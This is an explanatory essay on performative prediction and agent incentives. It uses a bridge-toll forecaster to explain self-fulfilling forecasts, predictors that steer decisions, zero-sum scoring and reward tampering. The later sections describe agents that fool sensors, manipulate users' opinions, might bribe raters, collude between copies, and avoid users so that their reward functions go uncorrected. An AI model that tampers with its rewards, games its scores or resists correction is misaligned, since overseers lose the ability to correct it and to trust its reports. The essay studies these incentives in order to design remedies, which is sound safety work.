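- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), the *performative risk*.

At the bridge with a = 0.8, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the optimal ones are 0 and 1. A forecast of 1 is not stable because 0.9 would score better on the outcomes that a forecast of 1 produces.

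Retraining leads to the stable forecast. Suppose the city starts by publishing 1, and each new version of the forecaster fits the mornings that the last version produced. The next forecasts are 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756, and the distance from 0.5 keeps shrinking by a fifth each time. A general theorem from the 2020 framework states that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved. At this bridge, retraining converges to 0.5, the worst-scoring forecast, whose penalty of 0.25 is the highest in the table.

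Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering performative risk, which they call learning and steering. If φ is the current model and θ its replacement, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the present data, which learning reduces. The bracket is the change in loss from moving the data. When the bridge forecast goes from 0.5 to 1, the first term is 0.50, twice the old penalty, and the bracket is −0.40, so the whole improvement comes from steering. The ICI test also gives 0.50, because it too keeps the forecast at 1 and the traffic as it was under 0.5.

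Everitt and colleagues expect a supervised system trained on independently produced labels to keep acting as if its answers had no effect, even when they do. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) is less confident and lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes without being trained to. The model might search over possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Selection among competing models might favour those that steer. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it knows that it can influence outcomes. Finally, developers might build powerful models without gradient-based updates, the small parameter adjustments that most training uses.

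### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule can guarantee that a self-consistent forecast is optimal. For any such rule and any self-consistent forecast other than complete certainty, some pattern of reactions makes another forecast score higher. This holds even when the reactions dampen the forecast's influence, so that there is only one self-consistent forecast.

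The proof starts with a world in which any probability the predictor forecasts becomes the true probability. Every forecast is then honest, and under a strictly proper scoring rule, some other forecast always has a higher expected score than the one in question. If the predictor's influence is very slightly weaker, the expected scores change only slightly, so the other forecast still scores higher, although it is no longer quite accurate.

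Such cases are not rare. If the reactions are drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the chance that an optimal forecast short of certainty is also self-consistent is zero. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found, using a simpler model, that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation.

The size of the distortion depends on the strength of the influence. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the bounds that Oesterheld and colleagues derive amount to these, where a is between 0 and 1:

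- The best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most a/2.
- It differs from the self-consistent forecast by at most a/(2(1 − a)).

With a = 0.2, that allows 10 percentage points of error and a distance of 12.5 points from the self-consistent forecast. In simulations with linear reactions, the worst cases reached both bounds for strengths up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the error shrinks because forecasts increasingly come true. At the bridge, with a strength of 0.8, a forecast of 1 is only 10 points from the truth but 50 points from the self-consistent forecast. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the jams that followed would find the forecaster fairly accurate.

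Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly generated patterns of reaction. The best-scoring list of probabilities was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true list and 0.15 from the self-consistent list. These distances depended more on the position of the self-consistent forecast than on the strength of the influence. These are toy models, so the averages give only a rough idea of what to expect from a deployed system.

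When several forecasts are self-consistent, the score also favors some over others. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, but the best forecast under the Brier score is 100%. That forecast produces a run with probability 94.6% and has an expected penalty of 0.054, while every forecast near zero has an expected penalty of at least about 0.078. A forecast of 10% would have matched the resulting probability of a run exactly, and the bank would probably have survived.

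For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome can build a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that such rules are practical, because they make the stakes extremely uneven. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for a small error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Boeken and colleagues later proved a more general impossibility result for classical scoring rules, which extends to forecasts conditional on what people do in response.

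### Whether steering is a fault

Researchers disagree about which forecast is preferable. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a forecast only if it matches what happens after it is published. Much of the machine-learning literature focuses instead on minimizing loss and treats the stable forecast as second best. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), whoever deploys a model usually wants the lowest performative risk, but many methods aim for stability instead because it is easier to reach and check.

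Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the clearest example of the loss-based view. He first shows that an algorithm can efficiently find *calibrated* predictions however people react to them. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The result holds even when the reaction jumps suddenly, as when a school gives extra help to every student below a cut-off, provided the predictor may randomise.

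Perdomo then constructs a case in which an almost perfectly calibrated predictor can still have a high error. Forecasts up to 0.5 produce a true probability 0.01 higher than the forecast, and forecasts above 0.5 produce one 0.01 lower. A predictor that mixes forecasts of 0.5 and slightly above 0.5 is almost perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, as bad as any predictor can do here. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would reduce the error to 0.01. He concludes that a good predictor has to steer the data as well as match it.

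This is correct as a claim about minimising the loss, but it is a poor guide to what a city should want from its forecaster. A program that announces a jam every evening, and causes one on 90% of mornings, gives drivers almost no information about which mornings will be different and makes traffic on the bridge worse. The calibrated 50% forecast is equally uninformative, but it doesn't fill the bridge. If the city wants to steer its traffic, it should specify which outcome it prefers, because the Brier score does not distinguish a clear bridge from a blocked one.

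*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no-regret algorithms, a broad class of learning algorithms, reach a generalised form of stability with no assumptions about how people respond. A no-regret algorithm's average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single choice in hindsight. The paper does not settle when stable solutions are also good, and it repeats the warning that a stable solution can have the highest performative risk possible.

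### When the effect is negligible

The incentive to change the outcome disappears if the forecast cannot affect it, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain or a traffic jam forecast that the city withholds until the morning is over. Counterfactual oracles are scored only on answers that nobody has seen, in an attempt to create this situation.

Short notice can weaken the causal path from forecast to outcome without removing it. Boeken and colleagues cite a project that limited its Covid-19 forecasts to short horizons, over which changes in public health measures would have little effect on the predicted numbers. Likewise, a traffic jam forecast published ten minutes before rush hour would come too late for most drivers to change their plans.

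Where some influence remains, its strength matters more than its existence. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most one percentage point when the strength is 0.02. As the influence weakens, the reward for steering shrinks even faster than this error, roughly with the square of the strength. In the example with a self-consistent forecast of 0.7, steering lowers the expected penalty by 0.005 when the strength is 0.25 but by only about 0.0001 when it is 0.05. The city would need millions of mornings to detect the second difference from the scores alone. A trial-and-error learner would need about as many, but a predictor with a good model of its readers could work out the benefit of steering without trying it.

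## What changes when a planner acts on the predictions?

A planner compares actions, so it needs to know what would happen under each. Suppose the bridge forecaster now issues two forecasts every evening, one for a toll of €2 and one for a toll of €8. The planner charges whichever toll has the lower forecast chance of a jam. The city then scores only the forecast for that toll, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other toll.

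These are *conditional* forecasts. They remove the kind of influence a published forecast has on drivers, but give the predictor a different reason to misreport.

### One forecast for each action

The forecast for the €8 toll cannot change the chance of a jam at €8. It can only change whether the planner charges €8. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome *forecast-invariant* when this is true. With the traffic history held fixed, the condition at the bridge is

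P(T | A, do(F)) = P(T | A),

which means that once the toll A is known, the forecasts F make no difference to the traffic T. They prove that a diagram guarantees this exactly when A d-separates F from T. The same condition decides whether the diagram guarantees that an accurate forecast exists at all.

Conditional forecasts solve the problem of the Covid-19 forecaster from the last section, whose every forecast was wrong. The forecaster can now predict an outbreak without social distancing and no outbreak with it. The government introduces social distancing, no outbreak follows, and both predictions are correct.

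The condition fails if the forecasts affect traffic other than through the toll. If the city publishes them, drivers can react to the forecast for an €8 toll as well as to the toll itself, and the old problem returns. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

A forecast can also still influence the outcome if the actions are described too vaguely. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for a forecast of how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecast that they will not enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, so it can still affect its own accuracy. Describing each action in more detail leaves less room for this, but requires forecasts for many more actions.

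### Steering the choice

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified the new problem in 2010. In their example, as Hudson retells it, a decision-maker chooses between two actions and wants the first of two possible outcomes. Action 1 produces that outcome with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The predictor receives the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores closer to zero are better.

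If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1, and the expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693.

Now suppose the predictor claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance of producing the first outcome, and stays honest about action 2. The decision-maker takes action 2, and the expected score rises to

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The predictor does better because action 2 is easier to predict. Its false claim costs nothing, since nobody takes action 1 and finds out.

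The same thing can happen at the bridge. On a busy morning, the true chance of a jam is 60% at €8 and 90% at €2. If the predictor reports these chances accurately, the planner charges €8 and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it reports 95% for the €8 toll instead, the planner charges €2 and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. On quiet mornings, the €8 toll is both the better toll and the easier one to predict, so misreporting would not lower the penalty. Over the year, the misreporting on busy mornings raises the share of mornings with jams from 32.5% to 47.5%.

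An auditor would find nothing wrong with this forecaster, because every forecast that anyone can check is exactly right. It gives a 90% chance of a jam on busy mornings and 5% on quiet ones, and jams occur at those rates. In the last section, the published forecasts that were advantageous were all at least slightly inaccurate.

Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule does not help, under these assumptions:

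- There is one predictor.
- The decision-maker always takes the action with the most attractive forecast and sees only that action's outcome.
- The scoring rule is *symmetric*, meaning that relabelling the outcomes makes no difference to it.

A modest standard for a rule is that it be *quasi-strictly proper*. Under such a rule, the predictor's best reports always lead to the decision-maker's truly preferred action and give an honest forecast for that action, and honesty about the other actions never lowers the predictor's expected score. No symmetric rule meets this standard. In the bridge example, a symmetric rule makes a 90% chance of a jam worth exactly as much to the predictor as a 90% chance of a clear road, so its scores cannot rank the tolls as the city does.

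Boeken and colleagues show that the problem is worse if the decision-maker may respond to forecasts in any way. Suppose an official charges €2 on busy mornings only when the forecast for that toll is 85%, and otherwise charges €8. The accurate forecast of 90% leads to the €8 toll and a penalty of 0.24, while the inaccurate forecast of 85% leads to the €2 toll and a penalty of only 0.0925, so a predictor that minimises its penalty gives a false forecast even for the toll that is chosen. Their impossibility theorem relies on responses of this kind, and it covers decision-makers who do not randomise and some who do.

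### Randomising over every action

One remedy is for the decision-maker to give every action some chance of being taken, so that any forecast might be tested. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how to score the predictor in that case. If the decision-maker takes action a with probability d(a), the rule divides the score for that action's forecast by d(a). A forecast with a 5% chance of being tested then counts twenty times as much if it is tested, so the predictor's expected total score is the same as if the decision-maker had tested every forecast.

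Suppose the bridge planner charges the better-looking toll 95% of the time and the other toll 5% of the time. These are the expected penalties on a busy morning:

| Arrangement | Honest forecasts | Reporting 95% for the €8 toll |
|---|---|---|
| Planner always charges the better-looking toll | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| Planner charges it 95% of the time | 0.233 | 0.104 |
| The same, with penalties divided by the probability | 0.330 | 0.453 |

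Misreporting is still profitable with randomising alone, but adding the division makes honesty the better policy. The predictor also no longer has a reason to prefer one toll, because the expected penalty is 0.33 whichever toll the planner favours.

Boeken and colleagues also find that if forecast-invariance holds and every action is sometimes taken, a single round of retraining on enough data gives accurate conditional forecasts, and later rounds leave them unchanged. The frequency of jams at €8 doesn't depend on the previous version's forecasts, so the new version has a fixed target to fit. In the last section, by contrast, repeated retraining slowly converged on the worst-scoring published forecast.

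Chen and colleagues also prove that the predictor has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the planner randomises and gives every action a nonzero probability. As the probability of some action approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit.

This randomization is tolerable for tolls, but a planner for a chemical plant would sometimes have to open the wrong valve in practice. If the predictor expects the operators to refuse when such an action is randomly chosen, it can misreport that action's effects without penalty. Hudson adds that the decision-maker may not know its exact probabilities, and that training on very rare actions takes a great deal of data.

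### Paying for good outcomes

In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer instead drop the symmetry of the scoring rule and pay the predictor in shares of the decision-maker's utility. A predictor that receives €1 after every clear morning has the highest expected earnings when the planner chooses the toll most likely to clear the bridge, so it has no incentive to steer the planner away from that toll.

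Shares can also elicit a forecast if their price rises as the predictor buys more. On a busy morning with an €8 toll, a share that pays €1 if the bridge is clear is worth 40 cents. The predictor therefore buys until the price reaches 40 cents, and the quantity it buys reveals the 40% probability. Under a €2 toll, each share would be worth only 10 cents. If the price starts at zero and rises by the same amount with each share, the predictor's expected profit is sixteen times as large at €8 as at €2, so it still recommends the better toll.

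This reveals the whole forecast only because the city cares about a single yes-or-no event. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, the predictor can have a strict incentive to be honest about the best action and its expected utility, but about nothing else in the forecast. If the city cares about average delay, the payments are the same whether the predictor forecasts a certain delay of 20 minutes or an even chance of no delay and a 40-minute delay.

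Adding a reward for accuracy brings back the preference for predictable actions. In one example, the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and a bad action leads to one outcome for certain. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, then under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest expert has an expected score of 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

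Boeken and colleagues get around this when utility runs from 0 to 1 and the decision-maker knows that the expected utilities of any two actions always differ by more than Δ. The decision-maker can then reward the predictor with the utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. This accuracy bonus is too small to justify recommending a worse action, but it rewards an honest forecast for the action taken. The bridge's closest choice is on quiet mornings, when the road is clear 95% of the time at €8 and 90% at €2, so a bonus of up to 0.04 would be safe. This does not contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose result covers predictors with any beliefs, including beliefs under which two actions are almost equally good.

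With several experts, the decision-maker cannot let any of them profit when the project fails, so it cannot let them bet against the project. It also cannot always pay more to the expert whose information changes its mind the most.

The larger problem is that the predictor now aims for particular outcomes, which many designers hoped to avoid by building a predictor. Someone also has to specify those outcomes. Hudson argues in *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post about his results, that a designer who could write down the right utility function in advance would already have solved much of the alignment problem. If the designer instead relies on people to report later how satisfied they are, a capable predictor could gain by bribing or threatening them.

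### Scoring only the error

The predictor steers towards actions whose outcomes are easy to predict because the Brier penalty includes the event's uncertainty as well as the forecast's error. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the error alone, using an estimate from repeated observations.

Suppose the forecaster reports f for n similar mornings with the same toll, and jams occur on a fraction j of them. The estimated error is

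(j − f)² − j(1 − j)/(n − 1).

The observed fraction j will usually differ slightly from the true probability q by chance, and the subtraction corrects for this. On average the result is exactly (q − f)², even with only two mornings at each toll, although small samples give noisy scores.

An honest forecast now has an expected penalty of zero at either toll, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the planner to the €2 toll. The method would even fix the published forecast from the last section. Forecasting a 100% chance of a jam, which led to jams on 90% of mornings, would have a penalty of 0.01, while the self-consistent forecast of 50% would have none.

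The score no longer rewards misreporting the untested toll, but it doesn't penalize it either. A predictor that falsely reports 95% for the €8 toll still gets a penalty of zero if the planner then chooses the €2 toll and the predictor's forecast for that toll is correct.

### Zero-sum scoring

A second predictor makes the subtraction possible after a single morning. Hudson scores each predictor by how much better it does than the other on the chosen action. With Brier penalties, predictor 1's score is predictor 2's penalty minus its own, and predictor 2's score is the reverse. If both know and report the true probabilities, both score zero at every toll, because an unpredictable morning raises their penalties equally.

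The planner also needs a rule for when the two forecasts disagree. Hudson's main result uses an *optimistic* planner, which judges each action by the more attractive forecast. The proof has to rule out two kinds of misreport, and the busy morning example illustrates both.

Suppose first that both predictors make a bad toll look good by reporting a 30% chance of a jam at €2, when the true chance is 90%. The planner charges €2. Either predictor can switch to an honest 90% without changing the toll, because the planner still acts on the other's report. The predictor that switches gains an expected (0.3 − 0.9)² = 0.36 at its rival's expense. If only one predictor had reported 30%, it would already be losing that amount and would do better to report 90%.

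Now suppose both predictors make the good toll, €8, look bad by reporting 95% when the truth is 60%, so the planner charges €2. If either predictor reports 60% instead, the optimistic planner acts on that report and charges €8, and the honest predictor gains (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225.

So neither situation is an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing its own. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the planner takes the action it would have chosen with full knowledge, and every predictor reports its forecast for that action honestly. Being honest about the other actions doesn't leave a predictor worse off. The result also holds when there are two predictors and the planner averages their forecasts, provided the planner's preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected utility theory.

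The causal diagram still contains a path from each predictor's forecast, through the toll and the traffic, to that predictor's score, so the graphical test from earlier would still admit an instrumental control incentive on the traffic. The incentive is absent here because the two penalties cancel, which depends on numerical values that the diagram does not include.

The guarantee for untaken actions is weak. On the busy morning, both predictors could report any figure above 60% for the €2 toll, and neither could gain by correcting the other. To get that toll chosen, a predictor would have to report a jam chance below 60%, which is at least as far from the true 90% as any figure its rival might report.

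If the planner always tested an action on which the predictors disagree, honesty would be strictly best for the predictors about every action. But with any noise in the forecasts, the planner would take more or less arbitrary actions. Hudson's more practical suggestion is to randomise only over actions the planner would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Under some conditions on how it randomises, the predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those actions, and the planner never has to try a disastrous one.

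Zero-sum scoring also makes long lists of actions manageable. The planner can split the list in half, ask for forecasts conditional on choosing from each half, and repeat with the better half. A list of 1,024 actions takes only ten comparisons, so the planner can use the detailed descriptions needed in the professor's lunch example.

A further theorem states that any symmetric scoring rule that meets Othman and Sandholm's standard must be zero-sum. Hudson's post adds the condition that honesty must be strictly best once the action is fixed. Otherwise, a designer could change the scores for reports that never occur in equilibrium. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are very unlikely to arise by accident. That seems right for predictors scored purely on accuracy, though the theorem does not cover asymmetric schemes such as shares.

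### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with higher expected utility. Hudson designed the training so that each update took account of how the forecasts affected the choice, which meant an ordinary predictor could learn to steer the decision-maker.

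With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate than under any other method, but accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's utility stopped improving at about the same time. The problem reinforced itself because training favored avoiding actions with bad forecasts, and avoiding them removed the pressure to correct those forecasts.

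Hudson tried two zero-sum versions. One scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to produce two slightly different forecasts. In both versions, accuracy across all actions kept rising, as did the decision-maker's utility.

The result for the identical copy follows almost directly from arithmetic. The two scores are equal for every action, so changing the decision-maker's action doesn't change the difference between them, and training doesn't reinforce steering. When Hudson used this version to retrain a model that had already learned to steer, it performed similarly to removing the choice from the update.

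The dropout version is more informative because its two forecasts disagree, as real predictors would. It removed the steering faster and more completely than either alternative, perhaps because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The main findings held when the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of predictors were changed. These results all come from one artificial world, and Hudson names tests on real data as the next step.

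### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

A planner can also go wrong by asking about too few outcomes. If it asks only about jams, it will not learn that a high toll sends ambulances on a longer route. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses a similar contest to find the shortest list of outcomes that a decision needs. One predictor proposes a list, and the other may split its entries into finer ones. The first predictor scores higher for a shorter list but loses heavily if a split changes the decision. The paper proves that no scoring rule can reliably get such a list from a single predictor.

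In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 wrote software tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, pick the better of two programs without seeing the code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under two, but the tests became less useful. Describing the contest in the prompt led to better decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. The models played only the first turn of the contest, so this is evidence that the description makes a good instruction, but weaker evidence about the contest itself.

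Hudson and colleagues then trained eight open models on rewards from a version of the contest. After training, six proposed fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate.

### Different information and identical copies

Hudson's theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose one of them knows nothing and reports 50% for every toll. Its Brier penalty is always 0.25, and subtracting a constant does not change anybody's incentives. If the planner averages the two forecasts and the rival reports honestly, the planner charges €8 on a busy morning, and the rival's expected score is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If the rival instead reports 95% for €8, the average for that toll rises to 72.5%, above the 70% average for €2. The planner then charges €2, and the rival's expected score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

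Chen and colleagues describe the same temptation in a market that pays experts for improving on the current forecast. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time, and the market gives 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the chances are 70% for A and 80% for B. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the market's forecast for B was already 80%. If the expert instead reports a figure below 70% for B, the manager hires A, and the expert is paid for improving the forecast for A.

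Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would handle private information and now doubts that one exists. The problem is difficult partly because the planner's choice of action reveals something about the other predictors' reports. Each predictor therefore has an incentive to forecast the outcome given that the planner chose the action, which may differ from its honest forecast for the action itself. Hudson suggests that equally capable models might have roughly the same information, so a predictor would gain little by guessing where a rival is weak, but he would not rely on this for very powerful models.

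When people hold different information, it can help to have one expert recommend an action and another forecast its result. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the first expert knows the best action and recommends it for a payment proportional to utility. The second expert then forecasts the result and receives an ordinary Brier score. Because the second expert cannot affect the decision, their only incentive is to forecast accurately.

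The obvious way to get two predictors with the same information is to run the same model twice, but the two copies may also reason alike. Hudson writes that copies behave as the theorem requires if the model follows *causal decision theory*, under which each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed and outside its control. He considers it an open problem to ensure that a model reasons this way and continues to.

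Suppose instead that each copy reasons that whatever it reports, the other will report too. Each then expects a score of zero whatever it forecasts. The copies gain nothing by steering the planner to an easy toll, because a zero-sum game has no joint winnings. But they also lose nothing by misreporting, so even a slight preference about the toll could determine their reports. The proofs above assume that predictors care only about their scores. Craig Boutilier developed scoring rules for experts who also care which decision is taken in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011).

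Hudson and colleagues argue that a single system without memory can play both experts without any incentive to collude. Lack of memory stops the copies from trading favours over time, but it would not stop them from giving the same answer to the same question. Their design also has the copies answer in turn, which helps more. If the second copy sees a forecast of 95% for the €8 toll, it can no longer treat that forecast as depending on its own answer, and it would earn 0.1225 by reporting the true 60%.

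## What does the planner gain by influencing the predictor or the evaluator?

In the one-morning diagram, the bridge planner can have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the traffic and the reading but not on the predictor, because the forecast comes before the toll. Over several mornings, the planner can also have an ICI on the predictor, because today's toll affects the readings the city uses to retrain it.

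### Three paths from the toll to the reward

Suppose the sensor is a roadside camera, and a toll of €2 attracts tall lorries that block its view. If V stands for the camera's view, the diagram gains the path

A → V → M → R

alongside the intended one through the traffic. Say that on busy mornings the lorries block the view half the time at €2 and never at €8, whether or not the bridge jams, and that a blocked camera reports a clear road.

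| Toll on a busy morning | Chance of a clear bridge | Chance of a clear reading |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | 10% | 55% |
| €8 | 40% | 40% |

A planner rewarded for clear readings now charges €2, and the bridge jams on nine busy mornings out of ten.

The path through retraining is longer. With subscripts for the mornings and P₂ for the retrained predictor, it is

A₁ → T₁ → M₁ → P₂ → F₂ → A₂ → T₂ → M₂ → R₂.

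A planner scored only on the first morning has no ICI on P₂, but a planner scored on both mornings can have one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule that narrows down what this incentive could be. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Every path from P₂ to the reward passes through the second toll, A₂. The planner might therefore charge €5 one morning so that the predictor learns what a €5 toll does, but it has no reason to make the forecasts worse.

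The rule stops applying if the city also publishes the forecasts. Drivers then react to the forecasts directly, so the planner could gain from a predictor that exaggerates jams and deters drivers from using the bridge.

For the last path, suppose the city replaces the camera's score with a reward model, W, which learns from drivers' daily ratings, D, how good each traffic situation is. The planner's toll can now affect its later reward by the path

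A₁ → T₁ → D₁ → W₂ → R₂.

Everitt and colleagues draw the same structure for reward modelling in their paper on safety frameworks. The path bypasses the second toll, so the planner can gain by making the reward model give higher scores as well as by giving it better information. If a month of terrible traffic leads drivers to rate ordinary jams as good, a planner scored over the whole year might get a higher score by causing that terrible traffic.

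### A wrong model and a changed model

A planner can also exploit a predictor's mistakes without influencing the predictor. For example, a world model's wrong prediction about the effects of a €90 toll can lead the planner to charge that toll. If the model is frozen, no arrow leads from the toll to the model's parameters, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on them. Deleting arrows cannot fix this problem, but limiting the permitted tolls would.

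Retraining would probably fix it, because a few mornings at €90 would show the model its mistake. But retraining also creates the arrow from the toll to the model. A designer who freezes the model keeps its errors, and one who updates it gives the planner a way to affect it. (Some training methods create a more direct link, by letting the planner's gradients alter the world model.)

### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

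Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with its evaluator. One is to tamper with the *reward function*, the program that turns information about the world into a score, by inappropriately changing the program or the feedback that trains it. The planner does this when it lowers drivers' standards. The other is to tamper with the function's *inputs* by changing how the observations relate to the world, as the planner does when it fills the road with lorries.

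Their example of reward-function tampering is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

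In the input tampering example, the agent sees only four squares and can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in view when the agent looks at the goal area. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal.

Both problems differ from a badly chosen reward function. If the city forgot to penalise noise, the planner could earn full reward on noisy mornings without tampering with anything. Designers who prevent tampering therefore still have to choose a good reward function.

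### Planning with the current reward function

One remedy for reward-function tampering is to have the agent evaluate all future states with its current reward function. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward function in force at time t. An agent with this remedy, choosing at time k, maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead. On Monday the bridge planner would evaluate the whole week's traffic with Monday's reward model, so making Tuesday's model more generous would not increase the total it is trying to maximise.

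However, Tuesday's planner will use Tuesday's model to choose the toll. This leaves the path

A₁ → W₂ → A₂ → T₂ → R₂,

where even R₂ now depends on Monday's model. A planner that takes this into account may try to stop the city from updating the reward model, so that Tuesday's toll still serves Monday's goal. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.

The planner can instead choose Monday's toll as if Monday's model would also set all later tolls. This assumption is false, but it removes the path. In the grid, the agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and the agent collects diamonds. The better version depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction.

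Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions behind these results. The reward function must not affect the world except through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world rather than later versions of itself. An agent that takes future changes into account also needs a reward function that reveals nothing about how the world will respond. The first assumption would fail if the city published the reward model and drivers changed their plans after reading it. Neither version of the planner changes the path through the camera, so lorries can still fool Monday's reward model on Monday.

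Another approach lets the planner anticipate corrections without gaining from steering them. The planner can treat drivers' ratings as evidence about what they want, which is assumed to be fixed, or it can use the reward function that the ratings would have produced under some safe, fixed policy. Either way, its only reason to influence the ratings is to learn more from them. That is usually welcome, but it could lead an agent to interrogate its users by force. The planner may also ignore a genuine correction if it misjudges the evidence, or if the safe policy would not have prompted the same correction.

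### Scoring predicted states

In principle, a reward function with access to the full history of actions and observations could give no reward for a blocked camera. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because it can reward the agent only for following that policy. A designer who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

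A more practical remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observations. The bridge planner's reward would then depend on the world model's estimate of the traffic. If the model accounts for the lorries blocking the camera, a clear reading doesn't change its estimate, which stays at a 90% chance of a jam on a busy morning with a €2 toll. The planner therefore has no incentive to attract lorries. In the grid, fake diamonds no longer increase the reward because the agent's beliefs can track where the real ones are.

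This works only if the model's beliefs describe the traffic itself and the reward function interprets them correctly. A predictor trained only to match the camera might forecast a 45% chance of a jam reading at €2 without keeping a separate estimate of the traffic. Scoring its predictions would bring the lorries back. Everitt and colleagues note that training on observations gives a model an incentive to track how the task is going only if some possible observation would reveal it.

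When the reward is computed from the predictor's beliefs, the predictor also becomes part of the evaluator. Previously, the predictor could affect the planner's reward only by improving the planner's tolls. Now a corrupted predictor could raise the reward directly by predicting clear roads. The designer can prevent this by scoring every future situation with the current predictor and the current reward function. A planner that takes later retraining into account may then have an incentive to preserve the predictor. A planner that ignores retraining has no incentive to influence the predictor, provided the reward function is fixed and the predictor affects the world only through the planner's actions.

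### Recommending posts to the original user

The best-known redesign of this kind comes from Everitt and colleagues in *Agent Incentives*. A system chooses posts to show a user, and its reward is the number of clicks. The posts also change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks.

The system can therefore have an ICI on the user's opinions. For instance, it might show posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

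In the redesign, the system's reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still change the real user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. The system keeps its instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the predicted clicks, which makes it choose posts the user would like.

The model must predict whether the *original* user would click on each post, which is harder than predicting clicks. Suppose 10% of users click on a political post when they see it by itself, but 30% do so after an infuriating article. A model trained on ordinary browsing records could learn this pattern and predict more clicks for the pair than for the two posts separately. The system would then gain by showing the infuriating article first, because the model's predictions would again include the article's effect on the user's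 opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually.

In the bridge example, too, a reward model trained on ratings from before the planner started would have to predict how drivers from that time would rate the new traffic, even after a year of tolls had changed what drivers expect.

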